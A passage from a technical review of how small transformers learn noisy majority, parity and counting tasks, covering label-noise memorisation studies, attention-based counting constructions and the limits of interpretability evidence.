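A better test would use a rule whose best predictor is more complex than the rule itself. Simplicity bias should then help the model find the true rule, while training only for accuracy on flipped strings would still favour the best predictor. Peters and colleagues give an example of such a rule, a weighted vote of six digits at a flip rate of 40 per cent, but do not report training a model on it.

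Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* that average sensitivity measures only the effect of changing one token at a time and doesn't explain why large language models often depend on just a few input tokens. They propose noise stability as a more comprehensive measure of simplicity.

Paren's follow-up, *Sometimes less is more* (2026), compares transformers with MLPs, which are feed-forward networks without attention, on parity tasks. Paren flips answers rather than digits, but the two kinds of noise are equivalent for parity because an odd number of flips among the relevant digits reverses the answer, and the chance of this is the same for every string. The transformers were more robust to noise, while the MLPs were better at learning complex parities when they had enough data. Paren considers the noise results consistent with those of Peters and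 colleagues. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, and only the transformers were trained with dropout and weight decay, two standard methods of preventing overfitting. These differences could explain some of the transformers' robustness.

### The true rule is still in the data

Strings with flipped digits can still contain enough information to identify the true rule, even when a model fails to learn it. In the third worked case, the correct answer is "yes" for 42 per cent of observed 111s, 14 per cent of strings with two 1s, 5 per cent of strings with one 1 and 2 per cent of 000s. A learner that accounted for the flips could infer from these percentages that the rule is "all three digits are 1".

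Cheraghchi and colleagues describe older results that make this precise. Shackelford and Volper showed in 1988 that an efficient algorithm can learn rules of this type from inputs with flipped digits if it is given the flip rate and the rate is the same for every digit. Goldman and Sloan later showed that the algorithm doesn't need to be given the rate.

For other rules, Weinberger and Shayevitz's formulas suggest a way to recover the true rule from a transformer's probabilities. Any rule on bits is a weighted sum of parities over different sets of digits, and the noise multiplies the weight of each parity over k digits by (1 − 2p)^k. If p is known, dividing by this factor recovers the original weights. So if a transformer had learned accurate probabilities for flipped strings, those would be enough to reconstruct the true rule, even if its yes-or-no answers followed the wrong one. Peters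 and colleagues do not report trying this.

The method becomes impractical when many digits matter. At p = 0.25, the factor for a parity over 20 digits is about one in a million, so a learner would need an enormous number of strings to detect the parity. Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon (2001) generalize this limit in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability*. They define a distance between rules after noise and prove that a class of rules is not learnable if that distance is too small.

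## What happens when the training answers are wrong?

A model can reproduce randomly flipped training answers only by memorising them, because nothing in the digits predicts which answers the experimenter flipped. Such label noise can therefore reveal memorisation that high accuracy on clean data would hide. Transformers trained on noisy labels sometimes ignore the wrong answers and sometimes memorise them. In several studies, networks that had memorised the wrong answers still held the correct rule or computed the right answers internally.

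Randomly flipping training answers doesn't change which rule predicts them best, provided that the flip rate is below one half and the flips don't depend on the string. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, the correct answer is still nine times as likely as the wrong one for every string. Peters and colleagues found that a wrong rule can predict better when the digits are flipped instead. Tasks with more possible answers tolerate more noise. If there are 113 possible answers and 80 per cent of the training answers are wrong, the correct answer still appears 20 per cent of the time and any particular wrong one only 0.7 per cent.

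Noise makes the rule harder to identify from a limited sample. Among 1,000 strings from the noisy majority training ranges, a faulty rule that puts the threshold at 51 per cent disagrees with the true rule on about 15. The faulty rule fits the training answers better than the true rule only if at least eight of those 15 answers are flipped. This almost never happens at a flip rate of 10 per cent, but at 40 per cent it happens in about one training set in five.

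### 1,000 examples with 100 flipped answers

Suppose that a training set has 1,000 strings, that the two answers are equally common, and that an experimenter flips 100 of them. Four kinds of model would score as follows:

| Model | 900 intact answers | 100 flipped answers, as given | All 1,000, as given | New strings, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the true rule | 100% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
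| Looks up stored answers, otherwise guesses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Copies the answer of the most similar stored string | 100% | 100% | 100% | at most about 90% |
| Follows the rule but stores the exceptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | close to 100% |

The first and last models get different training scores only because of the flips. Without the flips, both would score 100 per cent everywhere, and nobody could tell them apart by their answers.

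A model that scores 90 per cent on the training answers and 100 per cent on new strings has not learned the errors, but it may not have learned the algorithm. The 51 per cent rule would score about 89 and 98.5 per cent on the same ranges, so label noise doesn't replace tests at small margins. The scores also don't show that the model would learn the rule if it could memorise the errors instead, since it may have been too small to store 100 exceptions.

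Perfect training accuracy with chance accuracy on new strings shows that the model has memorised its answers. It might still contain the rule, with the memorised answers overriding it in the output. A score of 100 per cent on both sets shows that the model has learned the exceptions as well as something that works on new strings, but not whether separate parts of the network hold them. A model could score near 90 per cent on new strings by copying the answers to similar training strings (third row), so a score in that range does not establish that it has learned a slightly damaged version of the rule.

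### Transformers that ignore the errors

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* reports that transformers can learn the correct rule even when some training answers are wrong. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 strings of 40 digits, where the answer was the parity of four of the digits, and flipped 5 to 20 per cent of the answers. The transformers answered every clean validation string correctly, while their training accuracy settled at the share of answers that had not been flipped. In some runs, they began to memorise the wrong answers after enough further training. The LSTMs fitted all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and did no better than chance on new strings. They did the same when all the training answers were correct, so noise did not cause that failure.

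The same paper also tests majority with label noise. The answer depended on five digits in strings of 50 to 200, and the researchers flipped 10 to 30 per cent of the training answers. Transformers were again nearly perfect when tested against correct answers. LSTMs did well on the shorter strings, but their accuracy fell below 75 per cent on the longer ones, even though they fit every training answer, including the wrong ones.

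These results may make the transformers look better than they are, because the researchers tuned the settings extensively and, on the parity task, reported the best accuracy on unseen data, which favours models that don't memorise. The advantage over LSTMs also disappeared on related tasks where the strings vary in length, as they do in noisy majority. The paper doesn't examine how the transformers found the relevant digits or what changed inside them when they began to memorise.

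### Separating the rule from the errors

Researchers have mostly used modular addition to study the inside of trained networks. In this task, the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. The known solution uses neurons whose weights rise and fall in regular waves, so researchers can recognise the parts of the network that follow the rule.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, used remainders after division by 97, which gives 9,409 possible sums. They trained a small feed-forward network of 500 neurons on half of these sums, with 35 per cent of the training answers replaced by random ones. The network scored close to 100 per cent on both the training answers and the unseen sums.

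For each neuron, they measured how closely its weights followed a single wave. Most neurons fell into two groups, one strongly periodic and one not. The researchers then removed neurons one at a time from the trained network, in two different orders:

- When they started with the least periodic neurons, accuracy on the wrong training answers fell, while accuracy on intact answers and unseen sums stayed high.
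- When they started with the most periodic neurons, accuracy on unseen sums fell, while the network continued to reproduce the wrong answers.

Either experiment alone could be explained by one ability being more fragile than the other. Together, they are good evidence that the two abilities relied mostly on different neurons.

Doshi and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to prevent memorisation during training. At a moderate strength, the network reproduced only some of the wrong answers. At a higher strength, it gave the correct answer even to sums whose training answers were wrong, so its training accuracy was about 65 per cent and its test accuracy 100 per cent. Almost all the non-periodic neurons had disappeared. Even stronger weight decay eventually destroyed the rule as well. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output,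 had a similar effect on accuracy, but the non-periodic neurons remained and the network reduced their output.

Doshi and colleagues found that weight decay had the same effect on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer and made its input weights more periodic. The pruning experiment is the stronger evidence, but it was on the feed-forward network.

### A rule hidden by memorised answers

A later study, *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026), found the two abilities much harder to separate. Liu and Lu trained feed-forward networks on remainders after division by 113, with up to 80 per cent of the training answers wrong. At 80 per cent, the networks did badly on unseen sums, much like the lookup table in the example.

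Liu and Lu then split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and discarded all but the strongest. Accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent, so the original weights already contained the rule. A second network built from the discarded parts still reproduced many of the wrong training answers but did poorly on new sums.

The filter's design relies on the known solution, so the filter could be adding the rule itself. However, it doesn't change the timing, or phase, of the waves, which the network learned in training. In the known solution, the phases of a neuron's two input waves add up to the phase of its output wave, and the trained neurons approximately satisfied this condition. A network trained on entirely random answers would be a useful control, because the filter should recover nothing from it.

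Removing whole neurons, as Doshi and colleagues had done, helped much less than filtering, especially at high noise. When Liu and Lu filtered only the neurons that survived pruning, the result was still worse than filtering the full network. This suggests that many neurons carry both part of the rule and some of the memorised answers. The two studies differed in several ways, including the function each neuron applied to its input and the amount of noise, so the earlier study's clean split between neurons that carry the rule and neurons that memorise may be specific to its setting.

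Liu and Lu also tried a version of the filter on a transformer, keeping 20 frequencies in its output layer:

| | Intact training answers | Wrong training answers, as given | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

The filtered transformer still reproduces more than a third of the wrong answers, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. The separation is therefore only partial, and Liu and Lu call this evidence preliminary.

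### Memorised sums that depend on real addition

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on ordinary addition, using 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. They made every digit of the answer wrong in 5 per cent of the sums. For instance, one gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Most of their measurements concern the first digit of the answer.

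The model learned to add before it learned the wrong answers. Early in training, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen those correct answers. Later it switched to the wrong labels. By the end, it reproduced almost all the training labels, both wrong and correct, and also answered almost all unseen sums correctly.

The researchers then applied the model's output step to its intermediate layers, to see which answer it would give if it stopped there. For the memorised sums, the next-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent for always guessing the most common first digit. It gave the memorised wrong digit about 10 per cent of the time. After the last layer, the model gave the correct digit close to 0 per cent of the time and the memorised one close to 100 per cent. So the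 model seems to work out at least part of the correct answer before replacing it with the memorised one.

To find what was overriding the correct answers, Du and colleagues replaced the activity of the finished model's feed-forward neurons with activity from an earlier version, which could add but had not yet memorised the errors. Accuracy on unseen sums returned to 100 per cent, and the model reproduced far fewer of the wrong answers. The neurons' patterns of activity were broadly the same in both versions, with small exceptions for particular sums. One neuron, which normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, barely responded to 3536 + 4028, which the model had been trained to answer with 6108 instead of 7564.

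A correct answer may be readable inside a model even if the model doesn't use it to recall a memorised one, so Du and colleagues tested for this dependence on a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". To answer by reasoning, the model must first identify the mentor, Drew. To repeat a memorised wrong answer, it could in principle ignore Drew. The researchers removed whatever information about the mentor a linear classifier could detect in the model's intermediate layers. This made the memorised answers much less likely, though it hurt correct answers to new questions more. Recalling the memorised answers therefore relied partly on the reasoning.

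Switching off attention heads gave a less uniform result. In the addition model, the heads that read the first digits mattered more for correct addition than for the memorised answers, while the heads that read the second digits mattered more for the memorised answers. Du and colleagues conclude that the model spreads each memory over several parts of the input. They expect that enough label noise would destroy the model's ability to add, so their results apply to small numbers of errors.

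### Which comes first?

Doshi and colleagues observed a different order of learning. With weight decay, their network first fitted all the training answers, then suddenly became accurate on unseen sums, and only afterwards stopped reproducing the wrong answers. Du and colleagues acknowledge that networks don't always learn the rule first.

Liu and Lu report that their networks memorised wrong answers faster than correct ones at the start of training. They suggest the pattern may extend beyond arithmetic, because a network learning to recognise handwritten digits matched 10.9 per cent of the wrong labels after its first pass through the data, but 2.9 per cent of the correct ones.

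Chance can explain those figures without any memorising. A network that picks the correct digit for only 2.9 per cent of images picks one of the nine wrong digits for the other 97.1 per cent, so it will match a randomly chosen wrong label about 97.1/9 = 10.8 per cent of the time. The handwriting result therefore doesn't support the claim. This calculation can't explain the arithmetic results, though, because a network would match fewer than 1 per cent of the wrong answers there by accident.

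### Wrong digits in worked solutions

Training data can also contain errors in the steps that lead to an answer. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) further trained a language model with 410 million parameters on 20,000 addition problems with numbers of up to ten digits. Some versions of the data showed every step of the calculation, and others showed only the answer.

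When the researchers randomly changed 70 per cent of the digits in every finished solution, the model trained on worked steps still learned to add perfectly. At 90 per cent it learned nothing. If a changed digit always becomes one of the other nine, then at 90 per cent the correct digit and each wrong one all appear 10 per cent of the time, so the solutions contain no information about which digit is correct. At 70 per cent, the correct digit is still almost four times as common as any particular wrong one.

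The model trained only on answers was much less robust. Its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of examples that contained errors. In the comparison without noise, Havrilla and Iyer trained the answer-only model for 100 passes through the data and the other model for about 10. If they did the same with noise, the extra passes may have given the answer-only model more chance to memorise.

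Errors that carried over into later steps lowered accuracy more than isolated errors, even at lower rates. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can check a step against several earlier ones, which works for an isolated mistake but not when everything after it is wrong. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model does this checking.

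### Wrong labels inside the prompt

In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which each prompt contains a set of labelled points and one unlabelled point for the model to classify. The classes change from prompt to prompt, so memorising answers would not help.

The researchers simplified the trained transformers' weights until they could write the computation as a short formula. In each layer, every point moves towards an average of the labelled points, in which those with similar positions and labels count for more. The researchers recovered the same formula from transformers trained on prompts where each label had a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

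Averaging explains why wrong labels do limited harm. With three classes, 70 per cent of the points in a class keep their correct label and about 15 per cent get each of the wrong ones, so the correct label is still the most common in a large enough group. The limited harm is evidence that a learned computation can tolerate wrong labels. It doesn't show whether a model memorises wrong training answers, because these labels are inputs the model weighs, much like the votes in a majority task.

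### An experiment on noisy majority

The sparse majority results don't show what would happen on noisy majority, where the models of Fraknói and of Zsámboki and colleagues were trained only on correct answers. Flipping 10 per cent of the answers in their dataset would mislabel 700 of the 7,000 training strings.

The 16-head model is probably too small for a fair test. Each head affects the choice of answer through six numbers, namely the attention and the value it gives to a 0, a 1 and a 2 relative to the fixed markers. One overall constant brings the total to 97 numbers. At 32 bits each, they could hold about 3,100 bits, but specifying which 700 of the 7,000 answers are wrong takes about 3,280. The model would therefore fail to learn many of the errors even if it had no tendency to prefer the rule.

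A more informative experiment would add a large feed-forward layer after the attention heads and proceed as follows:

1. Train the model on entirely random answers, to confirm that it has room to memorise them.
2. Train new models on the data with 700 flipped answers, with and without weight decay, using several seeds.
3. Measure accuracy on the flipped answers separately for each margin. A model could fit a wrong answer for 51 1s and 50 0s by moving its threshold slightly. To fit one for 90 1s and 10 0s, it would need an exception.
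4. Test new strings that differ from a flipped example by one digit, to see whether the exceptions affect their neighbours, and longer strings, to see whether the rule still generalises.
5. Replace the feed-forward layer's output with its average and check the flipped examples again. Then do the same for each attention head.

If the heads count and the feed-forward layer only stores exceptions, averaging out that layer should make the model answer the flipped examples correctly. Averaging out the counting heads instead should damage the rule but leave the exceptions largely intact. If the exceptions are lost too, the memory depends on the count, as the memorised answers in Du and colleagues' second task depended on the mentor.

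## What changes when a model must count many symbols?

In the histogram task, a model must output, for each symbol in a string, how often that symbol occurs. For b a n a n a, the correct output is 1 3 2 3 2 3. A model for noisy majority compares the counts of two fixed symbols and gives one of two answers. A model for the histogram task must find which positions hold the same symbol as the current one, then output an exact count. Exact counts are a problem for attention because it computes a weighted average, which preserves only proportions.

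### From proportions to counts

Repeating the string b a n a n a doubles the count of each letter but leaves the proportions the same, so attention without information about position can't tell the repeated string from the original. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* to show that such a model cannot count when the length of the string varies.

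A token that occurs exactly once in every string, such as a start marker, solves the problem. Suppose that, at each letter, an attention head gives equal weight to the start marker and to every copy of that letter, and almost none to other letters. At an "a" in b a n a n a, the marker shares the attention with three a's and gets 1/4. At an "n" it gets 1/3, and at the "b" it gets 1/2. In the doubled string, which has six a's, the marker's weight at an "a" falls to 1/7. Dividing one by the marker's weight and then subtracting one always gives the count.

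### Comparing symbols or keeping an inventory

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) describes two strategies for the histogram task. The paper's models have one attention head, which sees the whole string from every position, followed by a feed-forward layer. A residual connection adds each symbol's own embedding to the head's output before the feed-forward layer. Both strategies start from orthogonal embeddings, meaning the dot product of any two different ones is zero. An alphabet of T symbols therefore needs embeddings of at least T numbers.

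In relation-based counting, attention compares the symbols. The start marker's embedding is the sum of all the symbol embeddings, so its score with every symbol is 1. Two copies of the same symbol also score 1, and two different symbols score 0. After the softmax, the marker's weight at a symbol that occurs k times in a string of length L is

e / ((k + 1) × e + (L − k)).

For b a n a n a, this gives 0.26 at the "b", 0.22 at each "n" and 0.20 at each "a". A single neuron in the feed-forward layer can extract the marker's weight. The output layer computes a score for each possible count. Each score is a different linear function of the neuron's value, so a different count scores highest in each range of values.

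These weights identify the count only if the length is fixed, because non-matching letters still get some attention. A count of two gives 0.22 in b a n a n a but 0.15 in the doubled string. Larger differences between the scores would push the weight on non-matching letters towards zero, which would remove the dependence on length.

In inventory-based counting, the attention head spreads its weight evenly instead of comparing symbols, so in b a n a n a its output is half the embedding of "a" plus a third of that of "n" and a sixth of that of "b". The feed-forward layer has one neuron for each symbol in the alphabet. At an "a", the residual connection raises the "a" part from 0.5 to 1.5. Every neuron then subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so the "a" neuron outputs 0.5 and the others output zero. The output layer translates 0.5 into a count of three, which also relies on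 a fixed length.

Which strategy a model can use depends on its attention. Behrens and colleagues prove that these sizes are sufficient:

| Attention | Strategy | Embedding dimension | Feed-forward neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, with start marker | Comparison | T | 1 |
| Raw scores without softmax | Comparison | T | 1 |
| Softmax, without start marker | Inventory | T | T |
| Same weights for every string | Inventory | T | T |

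A model that uses raw scores doesn't need the start marker, because the scores don't have to add up to 1. Each additional match raises their total, and at a fixed length the model can subtract the part that doesn't depend on matches. With softmax and no marker, the weights always add up to 1, so any component that all the symbols share is the same whatever the count.

### Accuracy at different sizes

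Behrens and colleagues trained these models on strings of ten symbols from an alphabet of 32. They tried 14 embedding dimensions and 14 feed-forward sizes, each from 1 to 128, with five runs per combination. They chose the strings so that all counts from 1 to 10 were about equally common. In uniformly random strings, about 75 per cent of symbols would occur only once, so a model that always answered "1" would be right about 75 per cent of the time.

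The results mostly match the table. Models with a start marker were close to 100 per cent accurate once the embedding dimension exceeded 32, even with very few neurons, and one with 45 dimensions and two neurons reached 99.9 per cent. Models with softmax but no marker came close to 100 per cent only when the embedding dimension and the number of neurons both reached about 32. Adding a second layer of attention and neurons changed little.

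For strings of 30 symbols, accuracy was much lower, even for models that were large enough in theory. Behrens and colleagues suspect this is because training becomes harder and they did not do more of it. As with the minimal heads for noisy majority, training may fail to find a solution even when the model can represent one.

### When embeddings overlap

If the alphabet has more symbols than the embedding has dimensions, the embeddings can't all be orthogonal, so copies of one symbol can affect the model's count of another. The model can still be right if this error is small, because counts are whole numbers.

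If the largest overlap between two symbols' vectors is M, the inventory strategy can give a symbol that occurs once in a ten-symbol sequence a reading as high as 1 + 9M, and one that occurs twice a reading as low as 2 − 8M. These readings are sure to stay separate only if M is below 1/17. With 32 distinct symbols, a known limit on how far apart vectors can point means this requires at least 29 dimensions, only three fewer than one per symbol.

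Letting attention compare the symbols as well reduces the number of dimensions needed much further. A non-matching symbol's overlap then enters twice, through its attention score and through the neuron that reads it, so its unwanted contribution is the square of the overlap. The model can now tolerate an overlap of up to 1/3, which requires at least eight dimensions by the formula (the paper prints seven). Behrens and colleagues built a working example with 12.

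Softmax can reduce the leak further by magnifying the differences between scores until non-matching symbols get almost no attention. The embedding dimension then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the alphabet size. In principle, four dimensions are enough for any alphabet, but the calculation needs extremely precise numbers, and no trained model learned such a solution. Trained models with softmax still performed better with small embeddings than those without it, which tended to overcount.

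### Is the vocabulary size a hard limit?

Yehudai and colleagues study almost the same problem, except that the model counts only how often the string's last symbol appears. They argue that counting changes sharply when the vocabulary size m exceeds the embedding dimension d. If d is at least m, the model can build a histogram from orthogonal embeddings, much like the inventory. If m is at least 2d, some pair of symbols must overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1). For d = 16, this minimum is 0.18, so if each symbol in the pair appears 50 times, the count for one of them is off by about nine.

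This rules out the simple histogram but not counting in general. Yehudai and colleagues give a second solution, CountAttend, that works with far fewer dimensions than symbols. It compares symbols through attention, as relation-based counting does, but marks the last position instead of using the start marker.

They also prove a limit for networks of any depth whose output can change only gradually with the input. With many symbols in few dimensions, two embeddings must lie close together, so the network receives nearly identical inputs for two strings whose correct counts differ by the full string length. But their bound on the distance between the closest embeddings is 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1), where R is the greatest length of an embedding. This is below the trivial limit of 2R only when m exceeds 2^d. At 16 dimensions, that means more than 65,536 symbols, while the largest vocabulary in their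 training experiments had 512. The theorem therefore can't explain a change near m = d.

Finding the highest symbol count is harder, because the model must track every symbol at once. Yehudai and colleagues prove that for a one-layer model, whatever its weights, the embedding dimension multiplied by the number of heads and the bits per number must grow in proportion to the vocabulary size or the string length, whichever is smaller. Their proof uses strings in which no symbol occurs twice within either half, so the highest count is two if the halves share a symbol and one if they don't. For the model to distinguish these cases, the head outputs must carry enough information about the first half to check it against any possible second half.

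Yehudai and colleagues trained models with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on strings of 50 to 200 symbols, and measured the error relative to the expected count. The error rose as the vocabulary grew, and eventually matched that of guessing the average count. Larger embeddings, more layers and more heads all delayed this. The abstract describes a strict drop at the threshold, but the paper's discussion of the results describes a steady decline, which fits the evidence better.

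Yehudai and colleagues also trained models on strings of 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 400. The error rose steeply as soon as the strings were longer than in training, which they interpret as a failure to learn the counting algorithm. But the models used a separately learned embedding for each position, and training never adjusted the embeddings beyond the 50th. The test therefore can't show whether the errors came from a bad counting rule or from the untrained embeddings.

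### The cost of large counts

The marker's weight is 1/(k + 1) for a count of k, so neighbouring counts soon become hard to tell apart as k grows. The weight is 0.0099 for a count of 100 and 0.0098 for 101, a difference of about 0.0001. In a majority of 101 to 100, the larger share exceeds one half by 0.0025, about 25 times that difference.

In CountAttend, the feed-forward layer must turn this reciprocal back into a count. Yehudai and colleagues claim that the number of neurons must grow in proportion to the length of the string. The layer approximates a curve with straight pieces, and their proof assumes that one piece can cover only a few neighbouring counts. This is false for large counts. The straight line through the correct answers for 90 and 100 is off by less than 0.27 at every count in between, so rounding would give the right count. About √n pieces are enough for counts up to n,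 or roughly 100 for counts up to 10,000. The required size still grows without limit, but much more slowly than they claim.

Behrens and colleagues' models need just one neuron because their output layer has a separate score for each count. That layer therefore stores the conversion, and it also grows with the largest count.

*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) compares these two kinds of output directly. The model counts the spaces in a string of spaces and letters, followed by an end marker. All letters share one embedding, so a large vocabulary can't cause the difficulty.

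If the output is a single number, a heavier marker helps. Let γ be the marker's weight relative to one space. In a string of n spaces, the spaces get a share n/(n + γ) of the attention. When γ is much larger than n, this is close to n/γ, so multiplying by γ nearly recovers the count. For 100 spaces, γ = 1,000 gives 90.9, which is wrong, while γ = 20,000 gives 99.5, just close enough to round to 100. The multiplier γ has to grow with the square of the longest length L. Two vectors can supply it together, so each must grow in proportion to L.

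Layer normalisation changes how fast the vectors must grow. They need to grow only as L^(3/4) if normalisation comes after attention and has a learned scaling factor. If it comes before attention and has no learned scaling, no vectors suffice beyond a certain length.

If the output layer has one score per count, the vectors can stay small at any length, but the gap between the highest score and the next highest shrinks as the length grows. In the models trained by Shaffy and colleagues, the smallest gap fell from about 0.001 at a maximum length of 100 to 0.000001 at 1,000, where only one of three runs counted correctly on every input.

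These results suggest that a model could also fail on longer strings because its weights are only large enough for the training lengths, even if it has learned a sound way to count. Shaffy and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for larger models, since their proofs cover only a single attention head.

### Do trained models use these strategies?

Zsámboki and colleagues object that Behrens and colleagues, in the 2024 version of their paper, only hypothesised the two strategies. High accuracy at a given size shows that a model of that size can solve the task, and a hand-built example shows one way it could do so, but neither shows which method a trained model uses.

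The 2025 version of the histogram paper does not address this objection, but it includes some evidence from inside trained models. Behrens and colleagues fed artificial mixtures of embeddings to the feed-forward layer of the 99.9 per cent model with two neurons. The predicted count changed with the start marker's share of the mixture and did not depend on which other symbols were present. This is good evidence that the layer reads the count from the marker, as in relation-based counting.

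However, the trained head's attention pattern differs from the construction's. The head still compares symbols, but it gives less weight to matching symbols and more to different ones, so the marker's weight should rise with the count instead of falling.

Other models also show signs of both strategies. A trained model with softmax and no marker needs the large feed-forward layer of the inventory strategy, yet its head gives more attention to matching symbols. When a model has the capacity for both strategies, Behrens and colleagues could not tell whether it uses one or mixes them. A stronger test would change the marker's weight inside a complete model and check whether the model's answer changes to the corresponding count.

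*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studies a two-layer model that reads 16 numbers and then writes out their counts. The paper reports that, in the first layer, each output position consistently attends mainly to the corresponding input number. This suggests that the model first looks up which number to count, but doesn't show how it then counts that number.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, come closer to what Zsámboki and colleagues ask for. They rewrite a trained transformer as a program, remove the parts that have little effect on its answers, and try to replace the rest with simple operations. They accept the result if it matches the model's answers on at least 90 per cent of inputs. For majority, they recovered a program based on a histogram of the symbols. The method often produced short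 programs for models that generalised to longer strings, but it failed on models that did not.

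## How certain can an explanation of a trained model be?

Researchers can be certain what answers a small majority model gives, but it is harder to be certain how the model reaches them, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Each kind of evidence rules out some explanations but not others.

| Evidence | What it would rule out in a majority model | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
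| The model is accurate on new strings | Rules that fail on those strings, such as a memorised table | Every mechanism that gives the same answers |
| A probe (a new classifier fitted to a head's output) finds the majority | That the head has lost the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Accuracy falls after the ablation of a head | That the model works equally well without the head | Whether the head supplies a count or only a constant |
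| A targeted change to a head's output has the predicted effect | Explanations that predict a different effect | Explanations that predict the same effect |
| A full account of the weights reproduces every score | A contribution from some overlooked part | Which of several equivalent descriptions to use |
| A proof puts a lower bound on accuracy | Undiscovered errors that would push accuracy below the bound | The mechanism, if the proof simply checks every input |

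The levels in the table don't always build on one another. For example, a researcher who ran a majority model on all 8.1 million combinations of up to 200 of each digit could prove how accurate it is on that range without knowing how it works.

Zsámboki and colleagues showed that a probe can find the majority even in many heads with random parameters, so probe results from trained models need to be compared with results from untrained ones.

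A targeted intervention is more informative when its result depends on whether the explanation is right. Suppose the explanation is that a certain head passes on only the share of 1s. We could replace the head's output with the one it produces for another string that has the same share of 1s but a different number of 2s. If the explanation is right, the model's answers should not change. Replacing the outputs of all the heads at once with those from a string with the opposite majority would tell us very little, because it would reverse the answer in any accurate model of this type.

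### Why one behaviour fits several mechanisms

In a majority model with one head, the difference between the two answer scores is a weighted average. Each token pushes towards "more 1s" or, if its push is negative, towards the other answer, and attention supplies the weights. The divisor of a weighted average is positive, so the numerator alone decides the answer. The model answers "more 1s" when

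a₁p₁n₁ + a₀p₀n₀ + a₂p₂n₂ + c > 0.

Here a is the attention a digit gets before normalising, p is its push, n is the number of times it occurs, and c comes from the start marker and the equals sign. With exact arithmetic, the model is right at every length if and only if three conditions hold:

- A 1 and a 0 cancel, so a₁p₁ = −a₀p₀, and a₁p₁ is positive.
- The 2s contribute nothing, so a₂p₂ = 0.
- The constant c is greater than −a₁p₁ and no greater than zero.

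Attention and push appear only as a product. One model could give 0s and 1s equal attention and pushes of −1 and +1. Another could give each 0 ten times as much attention as each 1 and a push of −0.1. With the same c, the two models give the same answer for every string, so no test of their answers can distinguish them.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for strings of brackets called bounded Dyck languages. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one, so [()] is valid and ([)] is not, and nesting depth is limited. The model predicts the next bracket. A programmer would do this with a stack, a list that gains an entry with each opening bracket and loses its latest entry with each closing one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that focus on the last unmatched bracket, as if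 reading the top of a stack.

The theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. To predict optimally at every length, the contributions of matching brackets must cancel in the second layer, much as a 1 and a 0 must cancel in majority. Otherwise, enough copies of the same matched pair would outweigh the rest of the string, and the model could no longer identify which bracket was still open. If pairs do cancel, a large enough feed-forward network can compute the optimal prediction. Many different attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention, which gives no information about brackets.

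The exact result assumes that the model is perfectly optimal at every string length and that layer normalisation is used without its usual small constant. For nearly optimal models, Wen and colleagues proved a weaker version, in which the pairs must almost cancel and come closer to cancelling as strings get longer.

Researchers trained two-layer models with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models reached at least 97 per cent accuracy on similar strings, but most did not have stack-like attention. To measure how much attention varied, they compared 40 random initialisations on a string of 16 brackets. The average squared difference between two attention patterns was 2.20 with positional information and 2.27 without it, close to the 2.85 for random patterns.

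Fixing the first layer as in the theorem, with one particular embedding, reduced this difference to 0.24. Training therefore found similar patterns from different starting points, although the theorem permits many others. The patterns still varied with the learning rate and the choice of embedding.

Attention patterns also predicted accuracy on longer strings poorly. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, models did better when matching pairs came closer to cancelling. Adding a penalty that encouraged cancellation improved their accuracy further. Attention patterns alone don't reveal cancellation, because it depends on the values too.

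Wen and colleagues similarly showed that inspecting a single weight matrix isn't always enough to tell what a transformer computes. They proved that one can approximate any given smaller transformer by setting individual weights of a large random transformer to zero. Two models made this way can compute different functions and still share whichever weight matrix a researcher chooses to inspect. They did not prove that training produces such models.

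The best reply is that careful interpretability work doesn't rely on single components. Wen and colleagues accept this and say their results do not contradict research that traces a whole computation through a particular model. For noisy majority, the warning applies to inferring a mechanism from attention ratios alone. A head that ignores the 2s and attends equally to 0s and 1s is useless if the two digits also have the same value vector.

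### How many explanations fit one network?

Examining the whole network may still leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using feed-forward networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An explanation had to list a sequence of logic gates and the neurons that carried out each one.

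The researchers searched in two directions:

- Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates.
- Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match the algorithms' intermediate results to neurons. Each match passed every intervention test, and both algorithms had perfect matches.

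The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one.

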